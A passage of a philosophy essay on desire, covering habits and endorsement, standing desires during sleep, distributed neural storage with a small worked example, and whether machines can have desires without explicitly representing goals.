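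She doesn't have to endorse the habit either, and may wish she didn't keep picking up the phone during dinner. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, and people can have similar wishes about their habits. By contrast, Amelia may be glad that she fastens her seat belt without thinking. Her desire to be safe gives her a reason to keep that habit, but it doesn't have to cause each movement.

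A habit can also start without serving a desire, and the person may come to approve of it later. If building work forces Amelia to use the back stairs for a month, she may keep using them afterward without having chosen to. When she notices that the climb is good for her, she may decide not to change, but this later approval doesn't explain how the habit began.

Endorsement doesn't settle whether something is a desire either, since people have desires they would rather not have. In *Review of In Praise of Desire*, Koi objects that the reward system doesn't distinguish authentic desires from inauthentic ones, though the distinction seems to matter when we ask whether an action is really the person's own. Koi allows that Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that authenticity depends on facts outside the desire. That reply seems right for Amelia's phone. A theory of desire only has to determine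 whether she wants it, which is a separate question from whether she approves of wanting it.

### Wanting something while asleep

Amelia's wish that her daughter finish school persists while Amelia sleeps. The disposition theory allows for this, because a disposition can exist when nothing is triggering it. The reward theory also allows for it. Schroeder holds that desiring something consists in the brain being organized so that a representation of it, if one occurs, will help produce a reward signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb with a switch. Thinking of the thing wanted flips the switch, and the learning signal is the light. The desire exists even when there is no signal, just as the bulb exists when it is unlit.

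A standard that required a desire to be readable from current neural activity would exclude this kind of organization. It would also imply that Amelia stops wanting her daughter to finish school whenever she falls asleep. Philosophers who recognize only active desires could accept that result. Anyone else has to apply the standard to what is stored in the connections between neurons.

It is possible to do so even if the same connections store several desires. Suppose that thinking of her daughter's schooling raises the firing of two cells by 1 each, while thinking of tea raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both cells connect to a third, whose response *R* reflects how much she wants whatever she is thinking about. If the strengths of the two connections are *w*₁ and *w*₂, then

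*R*(school) = *w*₁ + *w*₂

*R*(tea) = *w*₁ − *w*₂

With connection strengths of 5 and 3, the response is 8 for school and 2 for tea. Raising both strengths by 0.5 increases the response for school to 9 and leaves the response for tea at 2. Each connection helps to store both desires, yet one desire can change without the other. This requires the two thoughts to activate sufficiently different patterns. If thinking of tea raised only the first cell's activity, the same change would increase the response for tea from 5 to 5.5, and Amelia would want tea more because she had come to care more about school.

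A standing desire could therefore be separable, and changing the connections could change what Amelia does when she is awake. We could read the desire only indirectly, by reminding her of what she desires and measuring her response. That measurement could mislead, because a weak response when she is tired would not show that her desire is weak. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a parent who is sleepy or in a low mood may be less disposed to help her child without caring about the child any less.

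The standard also can't count everything that might lead to a desire as a stored desire. Perhaps Amelia has never considered whether she wants her daughter to learn the cello. If asked, she might think for ten minutes and find that she does. Before then, her brain could form the desire but had not stored it. Kirsh's criterion, that a system can extract explicit information in a few steps, suggests that a stored desire should become active soon after a reminder, without new deliberation. This requirement has a vague boundary, but some standing desires clearly meet it.

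### If people don't need it, why should machines?

If some human desires are not explicitly represented, even by this more generous standard, then explicit representation is not necessary for desire, and its absence can't prove that a machine has no desires. One such human desire would be enough for this parity argument to succeed. The argument would remove one reason for denying that machines have desires, but it wouldn't show that any machine has them.

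Dennett's view partly supports the argument, since he applies the same test to people and chess computers. He also explains why human desires might seem more explicit than they are. Someone who asks for baked beans would be surprised if the waiter asked how many, because her desire was never that precise. Having to put desires into words makes them more specific, and we may come to think of all desires as sentences stored in the head, whereas Dennett regards sentence-like desires as special cases.

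But parity between people and machines can also count against human desires, since someone can treat the two equally by finding desires in neither. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies Dennett's approach to whether a system is an agent, and a reader comments that the idea is most powerful when we apply it to ourselves. Few people will accept that they have no desires, so the parity argument usually starts by assuming that human desires are real.

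One reply is that people do have explicit representations in a weaker sense. The joint activity of many cells might carry a desire, and a readout might recover it in some settings but not all. If so, the parity argument fails as stated, because human desires do have the explicit representation required of machines. But the reply also lowers that requirement, since nobody could fault a machine for storing a goal across many units, or for using a code that changes with context, if human brains do the same.

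Another reply treats the standard as a guide to evidence, not a definition. A citizen without a passport is still a citizen, but a border officer who has never met her may reasonably ask to see one. We have other grounds for believing that people have desires, including our own experience and the biology we share. Those grounds are weaker or absent for a machine, especially one that has learned to imitate what people write about their desires. A goal that researchers could find inside the machine, and change with the expected effect on its behavior, would be better evidence than its words. This reply meets the parity argument best, because it doesn't require desires to be explicit but still gives researchers a reason to look for explicit ones. If they found no such goal, they would lack one kind of evidence, but they would not have shown that the machine had no desires.

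Bodily need and feeling might also be marks of human desire. Amelia's thirst keeps her alive, and she minds when she can't drink. But need can't be essential to desire in general, because people can want their teams to win and their children to finish school when their own bodies lack nothing. Feeling is a better candidate. Smithies and Weiss hold that desires give people reasons only because desires are dispositions to feel attraction or aversion. On their view, if a creature acted as we do but felt nothing, its motives would give it no reason to act.

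Arpaly and Schroeder would disagree, since they think a creature can have desires without being able to feel. Schroeder also argued that in mild depression, people's pleasure fades more than their desires do. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a depressed person might still be disposed to feel attraction in better circumstances. If desire requires feeling, a machine that felt nothing would have no desires, however explicitly it represented its goals. On that view, a person's unspoken wish could be a desire even if it were distributed across the brain and not explicitly represented anywhere.
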